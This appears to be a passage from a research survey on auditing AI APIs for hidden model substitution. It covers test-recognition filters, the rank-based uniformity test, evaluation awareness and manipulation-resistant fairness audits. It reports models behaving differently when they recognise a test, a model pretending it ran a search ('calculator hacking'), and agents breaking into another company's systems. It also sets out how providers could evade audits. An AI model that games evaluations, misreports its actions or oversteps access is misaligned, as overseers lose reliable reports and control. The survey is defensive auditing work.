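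Eisner tested 25 models on 600 of these problems. A model succeeded if it got every fact right and took the action that the documents required. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 80.3%, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 74.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 39.8%, although it came second at recovering individual facts. The overall success rate is more useful for a change test than the score on individual facts because it separates models more widely. If a provider served GPT-6 Luna in place of GPT-6 Sol, the success rate would fall from 74.2% to 42.3%. An auditor who knew the usual rate could detect that drop with a few dozen problems.

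Some models scored very differently depending on whether the task stated the question. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash did 37 points worse when it had to find the question for itself, while GPT-6 Sol did 14 points better. An auditor who replaced a third of the stated questions with unstated ones would lower DeepSeek's score by about 12 points with no change in the model. An auditor needs to take the same care with difficulty levels, but Eisner's results are hard to use for this. GPT-6 Sol's success rate without a stated question is 75% overall but between 95% and 98% at every level, so the overall and per-level figures cannot describe the same measure.

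Content filters are another source of false differences. Anthropic's filters blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of the 600 problems, though it did very well on the 14 it answered. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 problems written in formal notation but accepted some of those written as stories. Eisner reports refusals separately from wrong answers. If an auditor counted them as wrong answers, an update to a filter would look like a sharp drop in the model's ability.

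A provider that lacks the seed does not know the wording, clues or solution of the next problem. But the generator is public, and Eisner acknowledges that a laboratory could train on its output and learn its patterns. The claim that the benchmark resists contamination is therefore weakest when the provider is trying to beat it. An auditor could make such training harder by adding private settings and new kinds of clue, though the provider would see examples of them from the first test onwards.

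### Questions from new material

A model can't have trained on text written after its training ended. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, use this fact to build ArxivRollBench, a benchmark with a new edition every six months. Their program takes short passages from new arXiv preprints in eight fields and turns them into three kinds of multiple-choice question. The model has to put the parts of a passage in order, return missing sentences to their gaps, or choose the sentence that comes next. The researchers keep each edition private until they have used it once, then publish it.

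On the 2026 edition, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 55.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 54.4%, the highest scores among models that answered nearly every question. Random guessing would score about 25%. On an earlier edition, the models' rankings agreed fairly well with those on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.76.

The provider can predict almost everything about the test except which passages will appear. Liang and colleagues have published the instructions that accompany each kind of question, so a provider could route any request containing them to a different model, or train a model on similar questions made from older papers. It can also download the new papers as soon as the auditor can.

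A change test can also mislead when the two models have different training cut-off dates. Suppose an auditor writes questions from papers posted in March, and the old model's training data ends the previous December while the new model's ends in June. The new model may score higher because it was trained on the papers, even if it is no better at the task. The material has to be newer than both models' training data, and providers don't always disclose the cut-off dates.

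Liang and colleagues concluded that the method is stable, but their evidence that difficulty stays constant is weaker than it first appears. They generated the computer-science questions 32 times, and Llama 3 8B's scores varied by about 2.5 points, with a standard deviation below one point. But Llama 3 8B scored no better than guessing, and guessing earns about the same score on a hard form as on an easy one. The experiment also used the same papers each time, whereas a new edition uses new ones.

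Comparing the 2025 and 2026 editions avoids the second problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose public weights hadn't changed, scored 29.6% on the 2025 edition and 30.0% on the 2026 edition. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct went from 27.5% to 27.7%. Both models still score close to chance, so this is only modest evidence that the two editions are equally hard for a strong model.

The scores of two models reached through APIs changed more. DeepSeek's V3.1 rose from 28.4% to 33.9%, while its older V3-0324 fell from 40.5% to 37.6%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The fall could easily be chance, but the rise is almost three times the standard error of the difference. If the new questions were simply easier, both models should have improved. The scores alone can't show whether the served model or its settings changed, or whether the new questions happened to suit V3.1.

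Settings can affect a score more than any other factor. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.0% on the 2025 edition and 43.2% on the 2026 edition, where Liang and colleagues excluded the two-thirds of its responses that were empty. The increase almost certainly comes from how they collected and scored the answers.

Test items can combine new material with random values. *EternalMath* (2026) uses a language model to turn results from recent mathematics papers into templates for such items. A provider that has read the source paper still doesn't know the numbers, and it has had less time to train on the template.

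### Random test times

New questions don't help if the substitute is off whenever the auditor tests. Suppose a provider serves a substitute to everybody 20% of the time, perhaps in the busiest hours. An auditor who tests at 9 a.m. every Monday might miss it every week. If the auditor chooses each time at random, each test has a 20% chance of coinciding with the substitute. The chance that ten independent tests all miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one hits it is about 89%. If the substitute runs only 5% of the time, ten tests have a 40% chance of hitting it, and the auditor needs 59 tests for a 95% chance.

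A test given while the substitute is running can still miss it. If each such test has 70% power, the chance that at least one of the ten detects the substitute falls from 89% to 78%. Running ten tests also raises the chance of a false alarm, so each test needs a stricter threshold.

If the auditor runs one test a day at a random hour, a provider that recognises a test at 10 a.m. knows that it will not be tested again until midnight. The auditor can avoid this by deciding separately each hour whether to test, for example with probability 1/24. This still gives one test a day on average, but the provider cannot use the last test to predict when the next will come. Some days will have no test and others two or three.

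Each test should also be short. Collecting ten hourly log-probability readings takes ten hours, during which the provider may switch between models several times, and the average then mixes readings from both. Sending 250 requests within a few minutes avoids this but makes the test easier to notice. If the provider recognises the first few requests, it can switch to the original model for the rest.

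Random timing protects only against a provider that relies on a schedule. It does not help if the provider recognises the auditor's account or sends a random 20% of requests to the substitute at all hours.

### Proving that the draw was fair

A provider that fails a test may object that the auditor picked the items to make it look bad. The auditor could answer by publishing the whole pool, but that would ruin it for later tests. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes NoCherry, a protocol that lets the owner of a private dataset prove that a sample was random. An auditor could use it to answer the objection without publishing the pool.

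1. The auditor computes a *cryptographic hash* of each item, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the item. The auditor then adds a secret random string, called a *salt*, and hashes the result again.
2. The auditor signs the list of salted hashes and registers it with several independent servers, which record the time. The pool is now fixed, although nobody else can read it.
3. Everyone waits for a *randomness beacon*, a public source of random numbers that nobody can predict or control. NoCherry uses drand, a network whose members jointly produce a number every three seconds. The number that counts comes two rounds after the one current when the auditor signed.
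4. A fixed formula combines that number with the hash of the whole list to select the items.
5. After the test, the auditor reveals the selected items and their salts. Anyone can recompute the hashes and the selection.

The auditor can't influence the draw because the list is fixed before the random number exists, and the provider can't because it doesn't control the beacon. Election auditors also fix the list of ballots before drawing the random number, as Karamuk and colleagues point out.

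The salt is essential in a change test because, if the auditor published plain hashes, the provider could hash its logged prompts, compare them with the list, and identify every test item it had ever received. With salted hashes, the provider learns from the beacon that items 417 and 2,088 will be on the test, but not what they contain. Once the auditor reveals the items, they are no longer secret, which limits their reuse.

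For generated items and random times, the public number is not enough. If the auditor used it as the seed of a public generator, the provider could produce the same test seconds later. The auditor can solve this by choosing a long random key K and publishing its hash beforehand. When the beacon produces its number R, the auditor uses

seed = hash(K, R)

to generate the items or choose the test times. The provider can't compute the seed without K, and the auditor can't influence it because K was fixed before R appeared. Revealing K after the last test lets everyone check the result.

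Neither procedure shows that the pool was good. Karamuk and colleagues stress that their guarantee covers only the items on the list. If an auditor fills the pool with questions that are hard for one model, a random sample will be biased against that model too. Others can check for mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, by asking the auditor to reveal a random sample. If a pool of 1,000 contains 50 flawed items, a sample of 100 will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If only ten are flawed, the sample will include none of them 35% of the time.

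The auditor might also cheat by drawing repeatedly. Changing the salts or the order of the items produces a new list, and so a new selection. With ten flawed items, an auditor who secretly makes five draws and shows only the best can present a clean sample 88% of the time. NoCherry limits this by having each server accept only one list under a name agreed in advance. People who rely on the audit ask the servers afterwards which list they hold, and if the auditor can't produce a complete result for it, the audit fails. This works if at least one of the required servers is honest and the auditor can't start again under another name.

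## Can test queries pass as ordinary use?

Random items keep a provider from preparing answers, but they don't prevent selective routing. A provider that recognises a query as a test can send it to the original model, which can answer a new item as well as an old one.

Tests can be very easy for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from evaluations or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in every group of conventional evaluations, including private ones, as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py.

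Under the dilution rule, an auditor would need about 8,000 times as many test queries if the provider had a filter that recognised 98.9% of them. A working filter would probably be less accurate, because it would have to classify queries from the prompt alone, while GPT-5.2 was also given the answers. It would also have to cost less to run than the substitution saves.

The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. An auditor gains nothing by imitating these people, because the filter would send such requests to the original model too, so test queries have to resemble the other 95% of traffic.

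### What gives a test away

Wording is the most obvious sign of a test query. A benchmark question usually contains all the necessary information, has one right answer and specifies its format. People at work leave things out, make typos and ask follow-up questions.

An auditor can sometimes change the wording of test queries without weakening the test. *AgentProv* identifies models by which software tools they choose to use. When every tool's name was replaced with a random neutral string, or every description was paraphrased, it still matched each of the 12 models to itself and told apart all 66 pairs of different models. Such changes defeat a filter that looks for exact phrases, although a tool with a random name may look suspicious.

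Repetition is even easier to detect, because a provider can count identical prompts. Many providers already store recently processed prompts so that they can handle repeats with less computation. The two-sample text test and the fingerprint test by Miao and colleagues both repeat every prompt, so a provider can detect them this way.

Account activity can also reveal a test. A new account that sends 250 short requests in five minutes and then nothing for a month doesn't look like ordinary use. An auditor can spread the queries over several days, though the model may change during that time, or mix them into the traffic of a business that uses the API for real work. Neither method helps if the provider already knows which account the auditor is using.

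### The rank-based uniformity test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Xiaoyuan Zhu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes the rank-based uniformity test (RUT), which is designed to avoid suspicious wording and repetition. It sends the provider natural prompts, each only once. The auditor repeats prompts only on their own computer, where the provider can't see them.

1. The auditor draws prompts from real conversations. Zhu and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations between volunteers and ChatGPT.
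2. The auditor sends each prompt to the API once, and generates many answers to the same prompt from a stored copy of the model's weights, with the same settings.
3. The auditor gives every answer a *log-rank score*. At each position in the answer, the reference model orders all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the token that actually appears has a rank in that order. The score is the average natural logarithm of these ranks. An answer made up entirely of the model's first choices scores zero, and an answer with more surprising tokens scores higher.
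4. The auditor finds where the API's answer falls among the reference answers. For m reference answers,

r = (number scoring lower + U × number scoring the same) / m,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1.

5. The auditor repeats this for all n prompts and tests whether the values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Suppose an API answer has four tokens, with ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1. Its score is (0 + 0 + ln 3 + 0)/4 ≈ 0.27. Among ten reference answers, six score lower, two score the same and two score higher. If U is 0.4, then r = (6 + 0.4 × 2)/10 = 0.68.

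A single value of r cannot show which model the API serves. If the API serves the reference model, its answer is another draw from the same distribution, so r is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the API serves a compressed copy, its answers may contain more tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability, which would push the values of r towards 1.

The random number U breaks ties, which are common because short answers often consist entirely of first choices and so score exactly zero. If the auditor counted only the reference answers that scored lower, even an unchanged model would produce many counts of zero, and the test would raise false alarms.

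To check for evenness, RUT uses the Cramér–von Mises test. The auditor sorts the values of r from smallest to largest and computes

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²,

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest. The fraction (2i − 1)/(2n) is where that value would lie if the spread were perfectly even. For four prompts, these positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Values of 0.15, 0.40, 0.68 and 0.85 give ω² ≈ 0.03, while values of 0.68, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.97 give about 0.55. An unchanged model would exceed roughly 0.45 only 5% of the time, so the auditor would report a change in the second case.

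Zhu and colleagues chose the log-rank score because, in their experiments, it separated original models from altered ones more clearly than four alternatives, including the probability of the whole answer. But two different answers can have the same score. RUT also pools the ranks from all prompts, so a change that raised the ranks on half the prompts and lowered them equally on the other half could leave them evenly spread overall.

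### How well RUT detects changes

Zhu and colleagues compared RUT with Gao and colleagues' two-sample test and with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. Their KS test used the same log-rank scores as RUT. Each method could use 100 API queries, with answers of up to 30 tokens.

The substitute's share of requests ranged from none to all, and the area under the resulting power curve measured the test's average power over all shares. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test that cannot detect substitution averages about 5%.

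| Change | RUT | Two-sample test | KS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, stored in 4 bits | 39% | 21% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4 bits | 64% | 63% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 59% | 50% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8 bits | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8 bits | 13% | 16% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B, 8 bits | 5% | 9% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B, hidden system prompt | 89–90% | 77–80% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 9B, hidden system prompt | 86–89% | 75–82% | 85–87% |

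All three methods easily detected the hidden prompts, which were three well-known jailbreaks (instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety training). If a test's power jumped from zero to 100% at a certain substitution share, an average power of 89% would put that share at 11%. No method could reliably detect compression to 8 bits, and RUT's advantage on the 4-bit Llama model was very small.

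The KS test did worse on compression even though it used the same scores. One likely reason is that it pooled the raw scores across prompts. Some prompts lead to more surprising answers than others, and this variation can hide a small difference between models. RUT avoids this by ranking each answer only against answers to the same prompt.

Both tests used the same number of API queries, but RUT had more reference data. It used 100 reference answers for each of 100 prompts, or 10,000 in all, while the two-sample test used ten prompts with ten samples each. The two-sample test might have done better with the 25 prompts that Gao and colleagues used. Still, an auditor who has the weights can generate reference answers in private and with little compute.

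Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on 500 examples of either harmless instructions or harmful questions and answers. RUT had more power than the other methods in every case and detected the change within the first pass through the examples. It also did best when they swapped five open models for one another.

On live services, RUT flagged a difference in 96% of trials for Llama at Nebius and 99% at Novita, and the two-sample test gave nearly the same results. For Mistral on Hugging Face, the two-sample test flagged a difference in every trial, but RUT did so in only 19%. The service apparently left out the space at the start of each answer, and when Zhu and colleagues put it back, the two-sample figure fell to 21%. Few users would call a missing space a change of model, although it is a real difference in output.

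Random mixing reduces RUT's power too. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for small changes, the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the squared distance between the actual distribution of ranks and an even one. Mixing scales that distance by the substitute's share of requests, s, so the number of prompts again grows as 1/s². RUT may still avoid the further loss of power that occurs when a provider recognises the queries.

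### What natural prompts miss

Zhu and colleagues say they haven't tested whether a provider could recognise RUT's queries, particularly by looking for patterns across many prompts. Each request may look ordinary, but 100 unrelated requests from one account, all cut off at 30 tokens, look unusual. WildChat is also public, so a provider could store its prompts and look for exact matches. Private conversations, used with their owners' permission, would be harder to match.

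RUT needs the reference model's weights to generate answers and compute token ranks, so it cannot check a closed model. An auditor could score a closed model's answers with an open model, but would still need many baseline answers to each prompt from the API, which would bring back the repetition that RUT was designed to avoid.

A small sample of ordinary prompts can also miss a narrow change. A behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found this behaviour in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. At that rate, an auditor who sampled 100 conversations would have about a 3.5% chance of seeing at least one case, and would need about 8,500 for a 95% chance. Prompts sent without a browser tool would never trigger it.

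An auditor who suspects a change in one area, such as programming, can draw natural prompts from that area alone. If programming makes up 5% of ordinary traffic and the change affects nothing else, sampling from all traffic would take about 400 times as many prompts. But sampling from one area only works if the auditor has guessed the right one, and a provider may notice an account that asks only about rare or sensitive subjects.

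Another weakness is that WildChat's conversations are old. They date from 2023 and 2024, when its users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had newer models answer 100,000 WildChat prompts each and counted various kinds of misbehaviour. The rates differed from those in real ChatGPT use by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the prompts came from recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

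### Models that recognise tests

A model may recognise a test and behave differently even if the provider does nothing. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, and it can mislead an auditor who compares two versions of a model. Suppose the old version refuses 90% of dangerous requests, both in tests and in ordinary use. The new version recognises tests more often and refuses 95% of such requests in tests but only 80% in ordinary use. The auditor would report an improvement even though the model had become less safe in ordinary use.

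*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, where guessing gives 0.5. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest in each family did best.

These figures come from asking models directly, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. The figures also depend on which model wrote the transcript. Among real-use transcripts, this explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed, and every judge found those by Claude models the most like real use. This matters to an auditor who replays old conversations, because the earlier answers keep the style of the model that wrote them. Regenerating up to the last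 nine messages did not remove the effect.

A model's internal activity may differ between tests and ordinary use even if the model never mentions being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activity of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At each model's best layer, a simple linear measure distinguished WildChat prompts from benchmark prompts with an accuracy above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to benchmark prompts gave no sign that it suspected a test. The two kinds of prompt also differ in subject and style, so the measure may partly reflect those differences.

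Recognising a test is only a problem if it changes what the model does. The evidence that it does comes mainly from tests of safety behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or weakening a model's internal signals of test recognition changed its safety-relevant behaviour. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Williams and colleagues found explicit reasoning about being in an alignment evaluation in between 1.2% and 26.8% of such evaluations, and none in tests of ability. An auditor who measures accuracy in mathematics therefore has less reason to worry than one who measures honesty or refusals. RUT is also less vulnerable to this problem than a comparison of scores, because the API and the reference model receive the same prompts, and identical models should react in the same way.

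Telling the model that it is in real use doesn't solve the problem. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models given a system prompt to that effect still had a 15% to 55% probability of judging that they were being evaluated, because the wording of the prompts revealed the test.

Replaying real conversations works better. Williams and colleagues kept each conversation up to a user's message and had GPT-5.2 write the next reply. All three of their measures of evaluation awareness came within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. Tasks with tools are harder to imitate, because files and services must respond to the model. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the responses, with access to the original conversation, the code and records of past tool calls. A GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about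 as often as guessing would. OpenAI could do this because it had its employees' private data, which an outside auditor usually lacks.

Auditors can also make invented scenarios more realistic. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, generate several versions of each step in a scenario, ask a copy of the target model how to improve them, and keep the most convincing one. They also run coding tests inside software that resembles a real coding assistant. Combining the two techniques made the tests more realistic than using either alone. In a change test, though, asking for this advice through the provider's API would show the provider drafts of the test, so it would be safer to ask a model that the auditor runs privately.

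A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not always invalidate the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If real users bring the same strange or dramatic tasks to the model, it will be just as suspicious of them, and the test still represents ordinary use. An auditor can therefore keep unusual requests that real users would also make, but should remove details that real requests would lack, such as an obviously fake company or a project folder containing only the file to be fixed.

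## What can be done when the provider knows it is being audited?

Some audits can't be disguised as ordinary use. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that regulators currently have to notify a platform before they audit it. The provider may also set the terms of the audit. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation over six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved.

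Most of the theory of declared audits comes from fairness testing of systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The *fairness gap* is the difference between the shares of yes decisions in two groups. A provider passes if the gap is no larger than a tolerance ε. As in a change test, a dishonest provider wants the auditor to see better answers than its users get.

### How few altered answers it takes

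Godinot and colleagues calculate how many answers a provider has to alter if it knows which queries belong to the audit. Let d be the true gap and n_min the number of queries about the smaller group. One altered answer changes the gap by at most 1/n_min, so the provider has to alter at least

m = (|d| − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up. With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, n_min is 200 and each altered answer moves the gap by 0.005. Two altered answers therefore hide an excess of 0.01. If the smaller group accounts for only 40 of the 400 queries, one is enough.

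Even if the provider altered nothing, an audit of this size couldn't reliably measure a gap of 0.01, because chance alone typically moves the result by about 0.05 when half the decisions are yes. But the provider can also hide a larger gap of 0.10 by altering only 20 answers, or 5% of the audit. The earlier change test has the same weakness. It reported a decline if a model got 72 or fewer of 100 items right, so a substitute that gets 70 right needs only three more correct answers to pass.

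### Check queries with known answers

An auditor can look for altered answers by including *check queries*, whose true answers they already know. (Godinot and colleagues also call them canaries.) Here the true answer is the one the provider's system gives its ordinary users, which the auditor can find by asking the same question through the public API. Godinot and colleagues also suggest crowdsourcing the answers, but this is less reliable. People can say what the right decision would be but not what the system would decide, so an ordinary error by the system would look like manipulation.

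Suppose the provider alters m of n answers, and the auditor has k check queries. Let q be the probability that a check query looks like any other query to the provider. The probability of catching at least one altered answer is then

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ.

With m = 2, n = 400, k = 20 and q = 1, this is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. To raise it to 95%, the auditor would have to know the true answers to about 310 of the 400 queries, which would make the audit largely unnecessary. Check queries work much better against larger manipulations. If the provider alters 20 answers instead of two, the same 20 check queries detect it 64% of the time.

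### Hiding the audit among other queries

Godinot and colleagues propose R²esPIR, a protocol in which the provider must answer many more questions than the auditor will look at. It relies on *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for fetching a database entry without revealing which one.

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large candidate set C of N questions. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions.
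2. The provider answers every question in C and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the table, which lets the auditor detect any later change to the answers.
3. The auditor secretly draws an audit set S of n questions at random from C, adds the check queries, and retrieves the answers to these questions alone.
4. The auditor computes the fairness gap on S and compares the check queries with their known answers.

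The third step uses arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Suppose the stored answers are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends it. The provider multiplies each stored answer by the matching encrypted number, adds up the results and returns the total, which is still encrypted. Only the auditor can decrypt the total, which equals the third answer. The provider treats all four answers the same way, so it learns nothing about which one the auditor wanted.

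A provider that wants to pass now has to reduce the gap across the whole of C. Even then it could be unlucky, because a random S may have a larger gap than C does. Godinot and colleagues' main theorem says how many altered answers are enough to pass with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = (|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min,

where d is now the gap in C, and N_min is the size of the smaller group in C. The square root is a safety margin against an unlucky draw.

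If the 400 balanced questions in the earlier audit are drawn from a balanced candidate set of 2,000, a 95% chance of passing requires a margin of 0.21. To hide an excess of 0.01, the provider would alter (0.01 + 0.21) × 1,000, or about 220 answers, instead of two. This is 11% of the candidate set, so 20 check queries would detect the changes about 90% of the time.

This comparison overstates the protocol's strength, because the theorem gives a number that is sufficient but not necessary. A provider could skip the safety margin and alter just ten of the 2,000 answers. The gap in C would then equal the tolerance, and the provider would pass about half the time. Ten in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400, so the check queries would still catch it only 10% of the time. Under R²esPIR, a provider can no longer be certain of passing by altering only a few answers, but it can still take the chance.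 The risk of failing may deter a company that faces a large fine.

The margin can also be larger than the tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.05, the provider would have to bring the gap in C down to −0.16 to satisfy the theorem. This is impossible because the theorem is about the gap's absolute size, which can't be negative, so the most the provider can do is remove the gap entirely. This also shows that 400 questions are too few for such a tight tolerance. If half the decisions are yes, even a perfectly fair set of answers would fail about a quarter of the time.

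### How large the candidate set should be

Godinot and colleagues give no formula for the size of C, but they advise making it large, representative of real use and balanced between groups. Its size matters less than their theorem might suggest, because detection depends on the share of answers the provider alters. If C grows tenfold, the provider has to alter ten times as many answers, but the share stays the same.

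C has to be a few times larger than S, or the provider can guess too much about the audit. A tighter version of the theorem takes the size of C into account. With 400 balanced questions in S and a 95% chance of passing, the safety margin is 0.15 if C has 800 questions and 0.19 if it has 2,000. The margin never rises above 0.21, however large C is, so making C five times the size of S gives most of the benefit.

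The cryptography requires little computation or data transfer. Retrieving one entry from a 128 KiB database, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, took 1.1 milliseconds and 8 KiB of traffic. With an 8 GiB database, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB. These figures exclude the initial set-up. For a large language model, the main extra work would be answering 2,000 questions instead of 400.

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to seven combinations of data set and protected group, covering credit-card defaults, criminal reoffending and hate speech. The audit set was half the size of the candidate set, and the provider tried to hide half of its fairness gap. The largest gap was between racial groups in COMPAS, the reoffending data. There, the provider altered 39 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 under R²esPIR, and the chance of detection with 50 check queries rose from 68%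 to 90%. On the hate-speech data, where the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up 8% of the posts, the chance of detection rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

With only five check queries, the chance of detection roughly doubled in all seven cases, but this follows almost entirely from the assumptions. The tolerance was always smaller than the safety margin, so in the calculations the provider removed the whole gap under R²esPIR and only half of it in the ordinary audit. Removing the whole gap means altering twice the share of answers. A provider willing to gamble would still remove only half, and the auditor would catch it no more often than in an ordinary audit.

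### Questions that limit later changes

R²esPIR deals with a provider that lies during the audit. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers one that answers honestly and changes its model afterwards. The new model has to give the same answers to the auditor's questions, in case the auditor asks them again, but can change any other answer. An audit is *manipulation-proof* if no such change could move the fairness gap more than a small amount from the auditor's estimate.

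An audit can still work if the auditor knows what kind of model the provider uses. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose credit score is above a secret cut-off, and there are 1,000 possible cut-offs. The auditor can ask about an applicant in the middle of the range, then in the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. Ten questions are enough to find the cut-off. After that, the lender can't move it without contradicting one of its answers. If the auditor instead chose ten applicants at random, well over a hundred cut-offs would typically still be possible.

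For other kinds of model, Yan and Zhang find the best next question by treating the audit as a game against the provider. Let V be the set of models that agree with every answer so far, and V[x, y] the models in V that also answer y to question x. The number of questions still needed in the worst case is

Cost(V) = 1 + minₓ max_y Cost(V[x, y]),

or zero once the fairness gaps of all the models in V lie within 2ε of one another, where ε is now the error that the auditor will accept. The auditor asks the question with the lowest worst-case cost, and finally reports the midpoint of the remaining gaps. No deterministic method needs fewer questions in the worst case, but the calculation is intractable in general. Yan and Zhang also give a practical randomised method that needs somewhat more questions.

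The guarantee is worth little for a model that can represent any pattern of answers. In that case, as Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove, no way of choosing questions does better than random sampling. If the auditor has asked about a share s₁ of one group and s₀ of the other, the gaps that the provider could still produce span a range of

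2 − (s₁ + s₀).

Before the audit, the gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a range of width 2. An audit that covers a tenth of each group narrows that range only to 1.8.

In experiments with four kinds of model on three data sets, the range left after auditing a tenth of the data grew with the model's capacity (its ability to fit arbitrary answers). For simple linear models, the range was close to zero on the two larger data sets. For the most flexible tree-based models, it was almost 2 on two of the three data sets. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) similarly shows that a developer can often reverse one person's decision in a flexible model without changing any other scored prediction, and still pass an audit that only queries the model.

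Yan and Zhang's method also assumes that the provider answers honestly during the audit. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents an auditor that can tolerate some false answers. It learns how the model treats members of different groups relative to one another, without reconstructing the whole model. But the guarantee holds only if the provider corrupts each answer with a probability below one half, and a provider that chooses which answers to falsify has no reason to stay below that limit.

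### Private knowledge of the right answers

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give the auditor a private set of questions and their correct answers. An honest provider's system should answer most of the questions correctly. A provider that alters decisions to make two groups look equal will usually introduce errors, so an unusually high error rate suggests manipulation.

The auditor must keep the correct answers private, because a provider that knows exactly which responses the auditor would accept as honest can always find a set that looks both honest and fair. Privacy isn't enough if the correct answers already treat both groups equally, because the provider can then move towards equality without moving away from the correct answers, and the method never detects it.

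The method also depends on how many mistakes an honest provider's system might make. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits using photographs of celebrities and census data on employment. Providers could often hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. As the audit grew from 100 questions to 5,000, the amount they could hide fell to zero on one easy task, deciding whether a person was smiling. On the harder tasks, providers could still hide some unfairness in even the largest audits, because the auditor had to allow for more mistakes from an honest provider's system.

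This approach is less useful for a change test. A provider that hides unfairness tends to give worse answers during the audit, but a provider that hides a cheaper substitute gives better ones, because it uses the original model. Its error rate is then exactly what the auditor would expect from that model. The auditor could detect the substitution only by comparing the audited answers with the worse ones that ordinary users get.

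### From yes-or-no decisions to generated text

Private retrieval works the same way for a single digit as for a page of text, although a long answer may take several retrievals. Godinot and colleagues argue that their theorem extends to other measures if the auditor can calculate how much one altered answer could change the result. In an accuracy test with n items, one altered answer changes the score by 1/n. An accuracy test also has no groups to balance, which removes one of the protocol's main weaknesses.

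Check queries need more adaptation because a single mismatch no longer proves manipulation. A language model can give different answers to the same question even when the provider is honest. The auditor can reduce this variation by using multiple-choice questions at the lowest temperature, but some may remain. If an honest provider's answers differ on 2% of check queries, an auditor who sends 20 and raises the alarm at the first mismatch will accuse that provider 33% of the time. Counting mismatches works better. With 100 check queries and an alarm at six mismatches, the false-alarm rate is about 1.5%, and the test almost always detects a provider whose answers differ on 15%. For open-ended text, the auditor would need several answers to each question and a test that compares their distributions, so the provider would have to store several answers to every question in C.

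Manipulation-proof auditing applies least well to large language models. It requires a known and limited class of models, fixed answers and a manageable list of possible questions, and large language models meet none of these conditions. Godinot and colleagues proved their 2024 result only for yes-or-no classifiers, but its reasoning applies at least as strongly to language models, which can be trained to give almost any answer to a particular prompt without changing their answers to most others. The result also suggests that auditors lose little by drawing questions at random.

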